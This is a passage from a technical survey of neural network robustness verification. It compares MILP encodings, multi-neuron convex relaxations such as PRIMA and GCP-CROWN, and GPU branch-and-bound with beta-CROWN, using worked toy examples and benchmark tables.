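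The claim that MILP handles more than 100,000 ReLUs is based on the residual network. That network had 1,906 unstable neurons per image, yet verification took only 15 seconds. On at least half of the images the solver never branched, because the limits and the first linear program were enough to decide the result. The limits alone ruled out about seven of the nine rival classes. The training that made the network easy to bound also left it misclassifying 73% of unperturbed photographs. The result shows that a MILP solver can process a network of that size, but it doesn't show that the solver can search through thousands of unstable neurons.

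When the solver did finish, it found errors that an attack had missed. On a digit classifier trained for a radius of 0.4, a standard gradient attack found an error rate of 39%, while the solver computed the exact rate as 49%.

Tjeng and colleagues also made the 500-neuron network easier to verify by setting small weights to zero, including 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second's. This raised the ordinary test error only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The mean verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the solver ran out of time on 3% of images instead of 16%.

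### Tighter encodings

Like the triangle, the big-M encoding ignores the separate inputs that produced z. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 in the toy network, a is 0 and the ReLU outputs 0, but the relaxation lets A be 1. This error grows with the number of inputs. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, consider a neuron that adds up η inputs, each between −γ and γ. If half the inputs are γ and half are −γ, the true output is 0, but the relaxed output can reach γη/2, which is 50 for 100 inputs between −1 and 1.

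One remedy is to give every neuron two copies of its inputs, one for the on state and one for the off state. This gives the tightest possible relaxation of a single neuron, but in a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, it raises the number of continuous variables from 984 to more than 89,000.

Anderson and colleagues found an equally tight encoding that adds no continuous variables. It has one inequality for each subset I of the neuron's inputs. If the weights wᵢ are positive, c is the bias, and input xᵢ lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ, the inequality is

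v ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − s)) + s(c + Σ wⱼUⱼ),

where the first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second over all the others. For the toy neuron a, the subset that contains only x₂ gives A ≤ 1 + x₂, and the matching inequality for b is B ≤ 1 − x₂. These are the bounds that proved the property in the previous section, so the solver needs no branching at all.

A neuron with 100 inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ such inequalities, too many to write down, so the solver adds them only as needed. Given a fractional solution, a simple procedure finds a violated inequality, if there is one, in time proportional to the number of inputs, and the solver adds only that one. On digit classifiers, a few rounds of this cut the solving time of Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, by orders of magnitude. But the encoding is perfectly tight only for one neuron at a time. Once the solver joins many neurons into a network, the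 relaxation is loose again and the solver has to go back to branching.

### Where a full encoding fails

Better encodings have not removed the exponential growth. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) timed a MILP solver on 100 photographs. The solver's running time rose almost exponentially with the number of binary variables, from milliseconds to hundreds of seconds, and many runs hit the limit of 2,500 seconds. These problems had at most a few hundred binary variables. The residual network had far more, 1,906, but the solver settled most of its cases before it had to branch.

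E-Globe replaces the binary variable with an exact nonlinear condition. For a ReLU with input z and output v, it writes z = p − q and v = p, where p and q are non-negative and their product is 0. At least one of p and q must then be 0, so p equals ReLU(z). A nonlinear solver searches for an input with a small margin under these conditions. It may stop at a local minimum, but every solution it returns corresponds to a real input, so the margin there is an upper bound on the smallest margin. If that margin is negative, the input is a counterexample. On problems with up to about 180 binary variables, the search took at most 30 seconds. Above about 120, the MILP solver was typically 100 times slower, though it was sometimes faster on easier problems.

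The comparison is uneven because the MILP solver also proves that no smaller margin exists. E-Globe relies on linear bounds inside a branch-and-bound search for its proofs. It stops when the upper and lower bounds are within a chosen tolerance of each other, so it is formally an incomplete verifier.

A starker failure occurred on a 500-neuron network, which is small by the size bands adopted here. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, tested a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, trained without verification in mind, at a radius of 0.026. After attacks, 90 of 100 images remained possibly robust. With a limit of 10,000 seconds per image, a full MILP encoding proved only 40 of them robust and took 6,100 seconds on average.

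Whether the solver finishes also depends on the type of perturbation. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that can change any small set of pixels by any amount. A digit image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, and the verifier must rule out an adversarial example in each. The researchers gave Gurobi the whole problem at budgets of three to six pixels, after removing cases with a known adversarial example. On fully connected networks with 384 to 1,536 neurons, Gurobi verified 1,245 of 1,817 cases, in 59 seconds on average. On convolutional networks with 3,604 to 34,688 neurons, it verified none. FocusBranch, which divides the possible pixel sets into groups and bounds each group with linear methods, verified 1,599 of the fully connected cases and 1,200 of the 1,372 convolutional ones.

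### Keeping only some neurons binary

Most unstable neurons have little effect on any particular bound. Partial MILP therefore keeps binary variables for only a few of them and uses triangle relaxations for the others, and every bound is still sound.

Liao and colleagues' method works through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, it selects K earlier neurons to keep binary, uses the solver to compute the neuron's smallest and largest possible input, and uses these limits in the encodings of later layers. A network with N neurons therefore requires about N small problems, each with at most 2ᴷ cases, instead of a few large ones with up to 2ᴺ. The solver can handle all neurons in a layer in parallel.

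The result depends heavily on which K neurons are chosen. To find an upper bound for a target neuron, the method first solves one linear program in which every ReLU is relaxed to a triangle. It then compares each neuron's relaxed output in that solution with the output a real ReLU would give for the same input. For a neuron in the layer just before the target, the score is this difference multiplied by the weight connecting the two. If the weight is negative, the neuron's relaxed output is already the lowest allowed, which is the true ReLU output, so the score is 0. For a neuron further back, the method traces the effect of correcting its output forward through the layers in between.

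In the toy network's solution at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, each neuron's relaxed output is 1.5 and its real output is 1, so each neuron scores 0.5. But keeping only one of them binary would not help, because with s fixed at 0 or 1 and t still relaxed, the larger of the two bounds was still 3. The score can overestimate the benefit of making a single neuron binary, but Liao and colleagues proved that it never underestimates that benefit, so making a neuron that scores 0 binary on its own would gain nothing.

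On one test image, four neurons chosen by this score gave limits as tight as 24 chosen by an earlier rule, which used only weights and ranges in the preceding layer. Scores borrowed from branch-and-bound tools needed about twice as many binary variables. The programs grow with depth, so for the digit classifiers Liao and colleagues lowered the minimum number of binary neurons from 48 when bounding the second layer to 21 for the third and 11 for the fourth.

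The complete tool, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then uses partial MILP only on the images still undecided. α,β-CROWN is a verifier that combines linear bounds with its own branch-and-bound search, and it won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024. Refined β-CROWN is a variant that uses a full MILP encoding to compute precise limits for the early neurons before branching. The table shows the share of 100 images that each tool left undecided and the average time per image.

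| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, limit 2,000 s | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 × 100 | 500 | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| Digits, 8 × 100 | 800 | 58% (1,163 s) | 21% (102 s) | 15% (61 s) |
| Digits, 5 × 200 | 1,000 | 46% (930 s) | 9% (80 s) | 8% (71 s) |
| Digits, 8 × 200 | 1,600 | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| Digits, 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 50% (1,002 s) | not run | 10% (402 s) |
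| Photographs, convolutional | 16,634 | 20% (373 s) | not run | 11% (417 s) |
| Photographs, residual | 107,496 | 0% (2 s) | not run | 0% (2 s) |

On the first six networks, raising α,β-CROWN's time limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds settled at most five more images out of 100. Hybrid MILP settled far more images, and on the fully connected networks it also took less time than α,β-CROWN. Its advantage was smaller on the convolutional network, where it halved the share of undecided images but took slightly longer.

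Liao and colleagues cite the convolutional network as evidence that their method scales to about 20,000 neurons. They chose the first six networks because these are hard for branch-and-bound, so the table doesn't show how the tools compare on typical problems. The residual network has the same number of ReLUs as the one that Tjeng and colleagues verified, and its training also made it easy to certify. α,β-CROWN decided every image in two seconds, which left none for partial MILP.

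Choosing neurons well works better than encoding all of them and stopping the solver early. On one output of the convolutional network, partial MILP reached a better bound than full MILP at every time limit up to 2,000 seconds, and did so more than ten times faster. Full MILP would eventually reach the better bound, but Gurobi could not work through all the neurons in any practical time.

### Small exact problems inside other tools

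Refined β-CROWN uses MILP differently, applying exact computation where it improves every later step. According to Liao and colleagues, it works only up to about 2,000 ReLUs. It could run the full encoding on nearly all neurons in the five-layer digit networks but only some in the eight-layer ones, where it left more images undecided than Hybrid MILP. Many leading verifiers have moved away from a single large encoding. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes hybrids that keep linear bound propagation for speed and add cutting planes from MILP solvers.

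FocusBranch calls Gurobi only when its own bounds fail on a fixed set of pixels that it can't divide further, which happened in 7.4% of the cases it verified. On the smallest network, with 384 neurons, Deng and colleagues replaced Gurobi with α,β-CROWN, which was ten times slower on average. A general-purpose solver can therefore be faster than a specialised one when only three pixels are free to vary.

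Exact radii are also useful for testing other verifiers. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses MILP to find, for each rival class, the smallest perturbation that makes the network predict that class. At a radius just below the smallest of these, the network is known to be robust but this is difficult to verify, so a verifier that reports a counterexample there must be wrong.

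### Licences and processors

The choice of solver affects both cost and speed. Tjeng and colleagues repeated their test on the 4,804-ReLU digit classifier with two open-source solvers in place of Gurobi, which is commercial. Cbc took 19 seconds per image, against 3.5 for Gurobi, and only narrowed the error to between 4.30% and 4.82%, while Gurobi determined it to be 4.38%. GLPK took 36 seconds per image and ran out of time on almost 4% of them. Licences can also restrict research. Liao and colleagues could not run GCP-CROWN, a more precise relative of α,β-CROWN, because it requires IBM's CPLEX solver, which they could not access.

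These solvers also run mainly on CPUs. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, partial MILP used 20 CPU threads, while α,β-CROWN used more than 4,000 GPU threads. A MILP user can still work in parallel by assigning different images, or different neurons of the same layer, to different cores. Tjeng and colleagues verified all 10,000 MNIST test images on eight CPU cores in about ten hours, roughly as long as training the network took on one GPU.

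## What is gained by relaxing several neurons together?

Triangle relaxations give a bound of 3 on the toy network because they treat its two ReLUs separately. The MILP solver found the true maximum of 2 by splitting the problem into cases. A multi-neuron relaxation also gives 2, without splitting, by adding a single linear inequality that involves both ReLUs. On real networks, it is hard to find enough useful inequalities of this kind in a reasonable time.

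### The joint constraint on the toy network

Let A and B again be the outputs of the two ReLUs, whose inputs are a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. The upper edges of the two triangles add up to

A + B ≤ (a + b)/2 + 2.

This gives the earlier bound of 3.

ReLU(z) is the same as (z + |z|)/2, so A + B equals (a + b)/2 + (|a| + |b|)/2. The triangles use only the separate ranges of a and b, which allow |a| and |b| to be 2 at the same time. But a + b = 2x₁ and a − b = 2x₂ also stay between −2 and 2, and |a| + |b| always equals the larger of |a + b| and |a − b|. It therefore never exceeds 2, and

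A + B ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 2.

This is the exact maximum, so the property holds.

The improvement comes from the limits on a + b and a − b, which shrink the possible pairs (a, b) from a square to a diamond with half the area. The separate ranges of a and b alone would allow a = b = 2, where A + B is 4, so the joint constraint, which limits A + B to 3 there, would be invalid. The tightest convex region for the pair would then be the two triangles combined, and relaxing the neurons together would gain nothing.

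*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) uses the same two hidden neurons in its worked example. It also proves, more generally, that joint relaxation is strictly tighter than the triangles if, for at least one group of neurons, the region known to contain the group's inputs is strictly smaller than the box formed by the inputs' separate ranges.

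### From pairs to groups of k

The k-ReLU method divides the unstable neurons of a layer into groups of k. For each group, it uses DeepPoly to bound every weighted sum of the neurons' inputs with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities. For two neurons with inputs a and b, the eight inequalities are the upper and lower limits on a, b, a + b and a − b.

The method then cuts this region into up to 2ᵏ pieces, one for each on-off pattern. Every ReLU is linear within a piece, so the inputs and outputs there form a polytope (a region with flat sides) in 2k dimensions. The joint constraints come from the convex hull of the pieces, the smallest convex region containing them all. A linear program combines these constraints with those for the rest of the network.

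Computing an exact hull can take exponential time in the group size k, so Singh and colleagues computed it directly only for pairs and triples. For a group of five, they used the constraints from all ten of its triples. They grouped neurons with large triangle relaxations together, but this made little difference. On 100 test images, they certified 35 with this rule and 34 with random grouping.

Relaxing neurons jointly tightened the bounds on a deep digit classifier with 200 neurons per layer. The box that k-ReLU computed around the ten output scores was about nine million times smaller in volume with pairs of neurons than with single-neuron triangle relaxations, and 1.5 billion times smaller with triples. Because the box has ten dimensions, the range of each score shrank by an average factor of about 5 with pairs and 8 with triples.

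The clearest test of how much relaxing neurons together improves certification used a convolutional digit classifier with 3,604 neurons. With triangle relaxations of individual neurons, the verifier certified 20 of 100 images and averaged 9 seconds per image. With joint constraints, it certified 35, but averaged 477 seconds per image on a larger sample from the same test set.

### Approximating the hulls

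k-ReLU computed hulls exactly, which limited how many groups it could use. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) greatly reduced the computation needed for each hull, so it could use more groups. PRIMA divides a layer into blocks, typically of 50 or 100 neurons, then chooses overlapping triples within each block. A block of 100 has 161,700 possible triples, so PRIMA limits how many neurons any two triples may share. If two triples could share at most one neuron, at most 1,650 triples would remain.

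PRIMA also builds each hull in stages. For the toy pair, it would cut the diamond along a = 0 and b = 0 into four pieces. It would add the output B to each piece, with B equal to b where the second ReLU is on and 0 where it is off, and join the pieces that differ only in the sign of b. Then it would add A in the same way and join the two remaining pieces. Each join involves only two pieces, and the early joins take place in fewer dimensions than the final hull.

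PRIMA's joining step is approximate. It converts the two pieces to a dual form, where inequalities and corner points swap roles and joining becomes intersecting. The standard algorithm intersects with one inequality at a time, and the number of corner points can grow quadratically at every step. PRIMA instead applies all the inequalities at once. It draws lines from points that satisfy them all to points that violate some, and records where each line first crosses a boundary. This can miss corners, but a smaller region in the dual form corresponds to a larger one in the original, so the constraints remain sound. The result is exact in up to three dimensions.

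The time to compute one approximate hull grows with the fourth power of the number of input inequalities, and that number grows exponentially with the group size k, from 26 for three neurons to 80 for four and 242 for five. For a group of four, PRIMA took less than 50 milliseconds, while the exact computation took several minutes. Müller and colleagues nevertheless found that many small groups worked better than a few large ones, and they used triples in every experiment. On one digit image, PRIMA's regions for about 400 triples were a few percent larger than the exact hulls and were on average 200 times faster to compute. Both were about a third the size of the regions that the triangles allow.

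### One neuron with many inputs

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, which relaxes one ReLU at a time together with all the inputs to its weighted sum, gives an exact list of the inequalities this requires. Suppose a neuron has positive weights wᵢ and inputs xᵢ between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. Set every input to its upper limit, then lower the inputs to their lower limits one at a time. Let I be the inputs lowered while the weighted sum, including the bias, is still non-negative. Let ℓ be its value at that point, and let h be the next input, which makes the sum negative. The neuron's output v then satisfies

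v ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(x_h − L_h)/(U_h − L_h),

where the sum runs over the inputs in I. In the toy network, lowering x₁ takes a from 2 to 0, and lowering x₂ as well makes it negative. Here ℓ is 0, so the inequality is A ≤ 1 + x₁. Lowering the inputs in the other order gives A ≤ 1 + x₂, the bound that helped prove the property earlier.

Each choice of I and h can give a different inequality, and a neuron with 100 inputs may need about 5 × 10³⁰ of them. OptC2V, an algorithm based on linear programming, therefore adds violated inequalities only as needed, as the MILP encoding of Anderson and colleagues does.

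Active Set, from *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021), does the same without a linear programming solver. It works on the dual problem, where each inequality has a non-negative multiplier that measures its effect on the bound. The algorithm starts without multipliers for the exponentially many inequalities and improves the bound by gradient-like steps. From time to time, it searches each layer for a violated inequality and adds its multiplier. Memory use therefore grows only with the number of inequalities added.

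Unlike these single-neuron constraints, constraints on groups of neurons can use relationships between the inputs to different ReLUs, but k-ReLU and PRIMA summarise those relationships with only a few sums. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) notes that neither single-neuron nor group constraints are always tighter in theory, but that group constraints have done better in experiments.

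### What these methods certified

The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method certified, with the average time per image. The last column excludes misclassified images and those for which an attack found a counterexample.

| Network | Neurons | Training | DeepPoly | k-ReLU | OptC2V | PRIMA | Possible maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 × 100 | 510 | ordinary | 160 (0.3 s) | 441 (307 s) | 429 (137 s) | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
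| Digits, 8 × 100 | 810 | ordinary | 182 (0.4 s) | 369 (171 s) | 384 (759 s) | 428 (301 s) | 820 |
| Digits, 5 × 200 | 1,010 | ordinary | 292 (0.5 s) | 574 (187 s) | 601 (403 s) | 690 (224 s) | 901 |
| Digits, 8 × 200 | 1,610 | ordinary | 259 (0.9 s) | 506 (464 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 624 (395 s) | 911 |
| Digits, convolutional | 34,688 | for certification | 711 (21 s) | 736 (40 s) | 771 (102 s) | 775 (11 s) | 804 |
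| Photographs, small convolutional | 4,852 | adversarial | 359 (4 s) | 399 (86 s) | 398 (105 s) | 446 (13 s) | 482 |
| Photographs, larger convolutional | 62,464 | adversarial | 421 (43 s) | 459 (346 s) | no result | 483 (176 s) | 613 |
| Photographs, residual | 107,496 | for certification | 243 (12 s) | 245 (91 s) | no result | 249 (64 s) | 290 |

Joint constraints account for only part of k-ReLU's lead over DeepPoly on the first four networks, because k-ReLU also used linear programs to tighten the range of each neuron and a MILP encoding for the second ReLU layer. PRIMA used the same refinements, so its lead over k-ReLU is better evidence that additional groups help. That lead was 59 to 118 images on the ordinarily trained networks. It was only 4 on the residual network, where training had already made the network easy for DeepPoly and left little room for improvement.

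These counts are now mainly of historical interest. PRIMA left about 33% of images undecided on the 5 × 100 network, while the later Hybrid MILP left 13% undecided in a test of 100 images on a network of the same shape, at the same perturbation radius.

PRIMA also works with smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, for which computing exact hulls was impractical even for groups of three neurons. On one tanh network with 900 neurons, it certified 52 of 100 images, compared with 18 for DeepPoly, but took 183 seconds per image instead of 0.4.

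PRIMA's benefit over a GPU version of DeepPoly depended on the radius in tests on a 107,032-neuron network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. At 1/255, PRIMA lowered the average certified worst-case steering error only from 10.35° to 10.17°, and took 130 seconds per image while DeepPoly took 1.6. At 2/255, PRIMA narrowed the certified range of steering angles from 19.6° to 16.5°.

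### Why joint constraints are not always exact

For a network with one hidden layer, relaxing the whole layer jointly to its convex hull is exact in principle, because the output is a linear function of the hidden neurons and a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull. But with n unstable neurons, the hull may have to join 2ⁿ pieces, so verification is still hard.

With more layers, even unlimited computing time does not guarantee exact bounds. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, studied an idealised method that computes the best joint relaxation of every layer. In their example, the first layer maps a square of inputs to points (u₁, u₂) that fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network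 computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on these points. But the relaxation uses their convex hull, which also contains (1, 1), halfway between the tips of the spikes, where the value is 0.

A layer-by-layer relaxation has to keep the point (1, 1), and constraints on later layers cannot remove it. The lower bound is therefore at most 0, although the true minimum is 1. Mao and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large on other networks. Relaxing any fixed number of consecutive layers together doesn't solve the problem, and the result extends to sigmoid and tanh networks.

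Joint relaxations can still do things that triangles cannot. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) examines which functions can be represented by at least one ReLU network that a given relaxation bounds exactly. For piecewise-linear functions of one variable, such networks exist for all convex functions with triangle relaxations, and for all continuous functions with multi-neuron relaxations, using a single layer.

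No ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers has exact triangle bounds. Mao and colleagues prove that a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation can always be made exact by adding a polynomial number of ReLUs to the network, without changing the function it computes. Dividing the input region into convex pieces can also make the bounds exact, and multi-neuron relaxations need fewer pieces than triangles do. Practical verifiers more often split on individual neurons and use multi-neuron constraints to reduce the number of cases.

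### Joint constraints inside exact verifiers

PRIMA's main bottleneck was its linear programming solver, which ran on a CPU. MN-BaB, a verifier by Ferrari and colleagues, uses PRIMA's constraints inside a branch-and-bound search and replaces the solver with bound propagation on a GPU. It gives each joint constraint a multiplier γ, which can take any non-negative value.

The toy network shows how this works. The joint constraint means that 2 + a + b − 2A − 2B is never negative, so adding γ times this quantity to y can't lower it:

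y ≤ A + B + γ(2 + a + b − 2A − 2B).

For γ between 0 and ½, replacing A and B with the upper edges of their triangles gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 − 2γ, which is at most 3 − 2γ. Setting γ = 0 gives the old bound of 3. At γ = ¼ the bound is 2.5, which is enough to prove the property, and at γ = ½ it is 2, the exact value. MN-BaB uses gradient steps to find good values for multipliers like γ and adjusts the slopes of the lower lines at the same time.

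Ferrari and colleagues measured the effect of the joint constraints separately on two photograph classifiers, A and B, with the same architecture. Network B was trained with stronger regularisation, which made it easier to certify. The table gives the number of images certified out of 100 at a radius of 1/255, and the average time. At most 75 images could be robust on network A and 71 on network B.

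| Search | A, triangles only | A, with joint constraints | B, triangles only | B, with joint constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 30 (0.4 s) | 39 (13 s) | 58 (0.7 s) | 61 (4 s) |
| Standard splitting rule | 42 (247 s) | 47 (213 s) | 61 (78 s) | 63 (66 s) |
| Rule adjusted for computing time | 46 (219 s) | 48 (203 s) | 63 (65 s) | 65 (51 s) |

On network A, joint constraints certified nine more images without splitting but only two to five more with splitting, which had already removed some of the same errors. The constraints reduced the number of cases by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but with the standard rule the average time fell by only about 15%, partly because each case took longer to bound.

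The complete tool certified 55 images on network A, partly because of a new splitting rule that uses the multipliers to find the neurons whose joint constraints most affect the bound. The paper's headline gain of up to 28% comes from a third network, where MN-BaB certified 23 of 100 images and a rival branch-and-bound tool certified 18.

Each PRIMA constraint involves a single layer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. It accepts any cutting plane that a MILP solver might add. These inequalities can link neurons in different layers and include the on-off variables. The toy network's joint constraint is one example, and it removes the relaxed solution A = B = 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

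Leading verifiers ran out of time on some problems that a general MILP solver solved quickly, sometimes without branching. This motivated GCP-CROWN, which runs a MILP solver on the CPU with branching switched off, only to generate cutting planes. Meanwhile, a branch-and-bound search on the GPU uses those cuts in its bounds, again with one multiplier per constraint. The solver can produce useful cuts quickly even for networks that it could not verify alone.

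GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, taking less than 5 seconds on average. On the harder oval21, it verified twice as many problems as the winner of the 2021 competition. That winner was an earlier version of α,β-CROWN, the tool that now includes GCP-CROWN. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the cuts, although other changes to the tool could account for some of the difference.

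BICCOS, the algorithm in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), derives cuts from parts of the search it has already finished. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for every input that switches neuron 3 on and neuron 7 off. No counterexample can have that combination, so the verifier can require the on-off variables s₃ and s₇ to satisfy s₃ + (1 − s₇) ≤ 1. This cut excludes some real inputs, but only ones already proved safe, and it can tighten the bounds in other parts of the search. The paper reports that BICCOS solved benchmarks too large for earlier verifiers based on cutting planes. This doesn't show how many more problems a verifier solves when only the cuts are added.

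### Joint constraints for only a few neurons

Most multi-neuron methods generate constraints for as many neurons as is computationally feasible. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) generates them for only two or three neurons at a time. Its method starts with DeepPoly, then scores each unstable neuron with a rule adapted from branch-and-bound, which estimates how fixing the neuron's state would affect the output's range. It picks the layer with the highest total score and the two or three highest-scoring neurons in that layer.

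The method builds 4 joint inequalities for two neurons and 20 for three, and it would need 72 for four. It tightens each inequality by bounding every on-off combination separately and keeping the weakest bound, so that the inequality holds for all of them. Linear programs then use the new constraints to narrow the ranges of neurons throughout the network. The process repeats up to ten times, but only before the search begins. After each split, the verifier returns to plain DeepPoly, because repeating the joint computation would take too long.

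Shmuel and Katz added the method to the verifier Marabou and compared it with DeepPoly alone and with a version that used joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons. Each problem had a time limit of 14,100 seconds, or almost four hours. The table shows the number of problems solved.

| Digit classifier | Problems | DeepPoly alone | Constraints for a few neurons | Constraints for nearly all |
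|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The partial method solved 49% more problems than DeepPoly alone, but 65 of the 99 additional problems came from one network, the 8 × 100 classifier. The evidence is also narrow because the 144 problems for the last four networks in the table all use the same digit image, with different radii and rival classes. None of the six networks uses only ordinary ReLUs, and the leaky ReLU networks have at most 800 hidden neurons. Plain Marabou was faster on many easy problems because the extra constraints were unnecessary.

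Computing constraints for nearly all neurons usually took too long, but this method did best on the network with bilinear and softmax operations. It solved all 36 problems there, in 6,485 seconds on average, while the partial method solved 29, averaging 54 seconds on those.

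## How does branch-and-bound reach an exact answer on larger networks?

Given enough time, branch-and-bound (BaB) reaches an exact answer, whereas joint constraints can tighten a bound but may never make it exact on networks with several layers. Like a MILP solver, BaB splits unstable neurons into their on and off cases. But it bounds each case with linear bound propagation, which is fast enough to process hundreds of thousands of cases in a few minutes.

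### The algorithm

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) brought earlier exact verifiers from several research communities into one branch-and-bound framework. The framework has two replaceable parts, an incomplete verifier that computes bounds and a rule that chooses which neuron to split. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still presents the algorithm in this form.

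1. Bound the output over the whole region. If the bound proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, find the input where the relaxed network violates the property most, and run the real network on it. If the real output also violates the property, this input is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. If not, choose an unstable neuron and create two cases, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero.
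4. Bound both cases and discard any that the bound proves. Return to step 2 with one of the remaining cases. If none remain, the property holds.

Each split makes one ReLU linear. The tighter bounds in a case may also show that other neurons never change sign there. *Learning to Split* (2025), which trains a splitting rule by reinforcement learning, notes that the search never has to branch on those neurons. Once a case has no unstable neurons left, the network is linear there and a verifier can solve the case exactly, so the search must end. If the user stops it early, the worst bound among the open cases is still a valid bound for the whole region.

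The table shows the search on the toy network, where a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂ and the threshold for y is 2.5.

| Case | Linear bound on y | Largest value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| no splits | x₁ + 2 | 3 | split on a |
| a ≤ 0 | ½b + 1 | 2 | close |
| a ≥ 0 | a + ½b + 1 | 3 | split on b |
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | a | 2 | close |
| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | a + b = 2x₁ | 2 | close |

The first bound reaches 3 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, but the network outputs 2 there, so this input is not a counterexample. Branch-and-bound proves the property after computing five bounds, the same number of steps the MILP solver needed.

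### Carrying a split through the bounds

The toy network is unusually simple because each case only requires replacing a ReLU with a linear function. A split also restricts the inputs, and so the values other neurons can take. Ordinary linear bound propagation doesn't use this restriction. It takes the worst case over the whole box, including inputs that belong to other cases.

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, use a small network on which this matters. Its output is f = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), with

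z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7,

where x₁ lies between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1. The aim is to show that f is never negative in the case z₁ ≤ 0. (The other case contains a counterexample, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.) The first ReLU is off, so f = −ReLU(z₂). Over the whole box, z₂ runs from −13 to 5, and the upper line of its triangle gives

f ≥ −(5/18)(z₂ + 13) ≥ −5.

But z₂ reaches 5 only at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, where z₁ is 22, so that input does not belong to this case.

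β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, introduced, adds the split constraint to the bound with a non-negative multiplier β, just as MN-BaB later did for joint constraints:

f ≥ −(5/18)(z₂ + 13) + βz₁.

This is sound because z₁ is never positive here, so the new term can only lower the right-hand side. At β = 25/18 the x₁ terms cancel and the bound rises from −5 to about −2.8. β-CROWN uses gradient steps to optimize β together with the slopes of the lower lines. In a deeper network, it adds one term for each split neuron when the backward substitution passes that neuron's layer, which takes little extra computation. Wang and colleagues proved that the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as a linear program for the same case, provided the limits on the intermediate neurons stay fixed.

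A bound of −2.8 is still negative, so the verifier also splits z₂. If z₂ ≤ 0, the output is 0 and the verifier closes the case. The other case is empty because no input satisfies both z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, but plain linear bounds can't detect this. They would give −5 and leave nothing to split, so a BaB verifier that used them would need a linear programming solver to be complete. With multipliers, the lower bound of an empty case can grow without limit, and the verifier discards the case once the bound passes zero.

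### Thousands of cases at once

All cases share the same weights and differ only in which neurons are fixed and in the values of their slopes and multipliers, so a GPU can process them in batches with the same matrix operations. Wang and colleagues used batches of up to 4,096 cases. They measured the effect on three CIFAR-10 classifiers, Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (6,756). Each classifier had 100 properties to verify, with a one-hour limit for each property. The table gives the average number of branches, the average time and the share of properties that timed out.

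| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILP solver adapted to networks | 2,850 s, 68% | 2,418 s, 46% | 2,302 s, 40% |
| BaB with linear programs | 1,021 branches, 2,368 s, 36% | 813 branches, 2,871 s, 49% | 401 branches, 2,751 s, 39% |
| BaB with β-CROWN | 509,609 branches, 226 s, 6% | 217,691 branches, 118 s, 3% | 205 branches, 6 s, 0% |

The verifiers in the last two rows use the same branching rule, so their results differ mainly because they compute bounds differently, although the earlier results also come from different hardware. On Base, β-CROWN processed about 5,000 times as many branches per second. The multipliers also mattered. The earlier GPU verifier of Xu and colleagues, which could not use split constraints, timed out on 17% of the Base properties.

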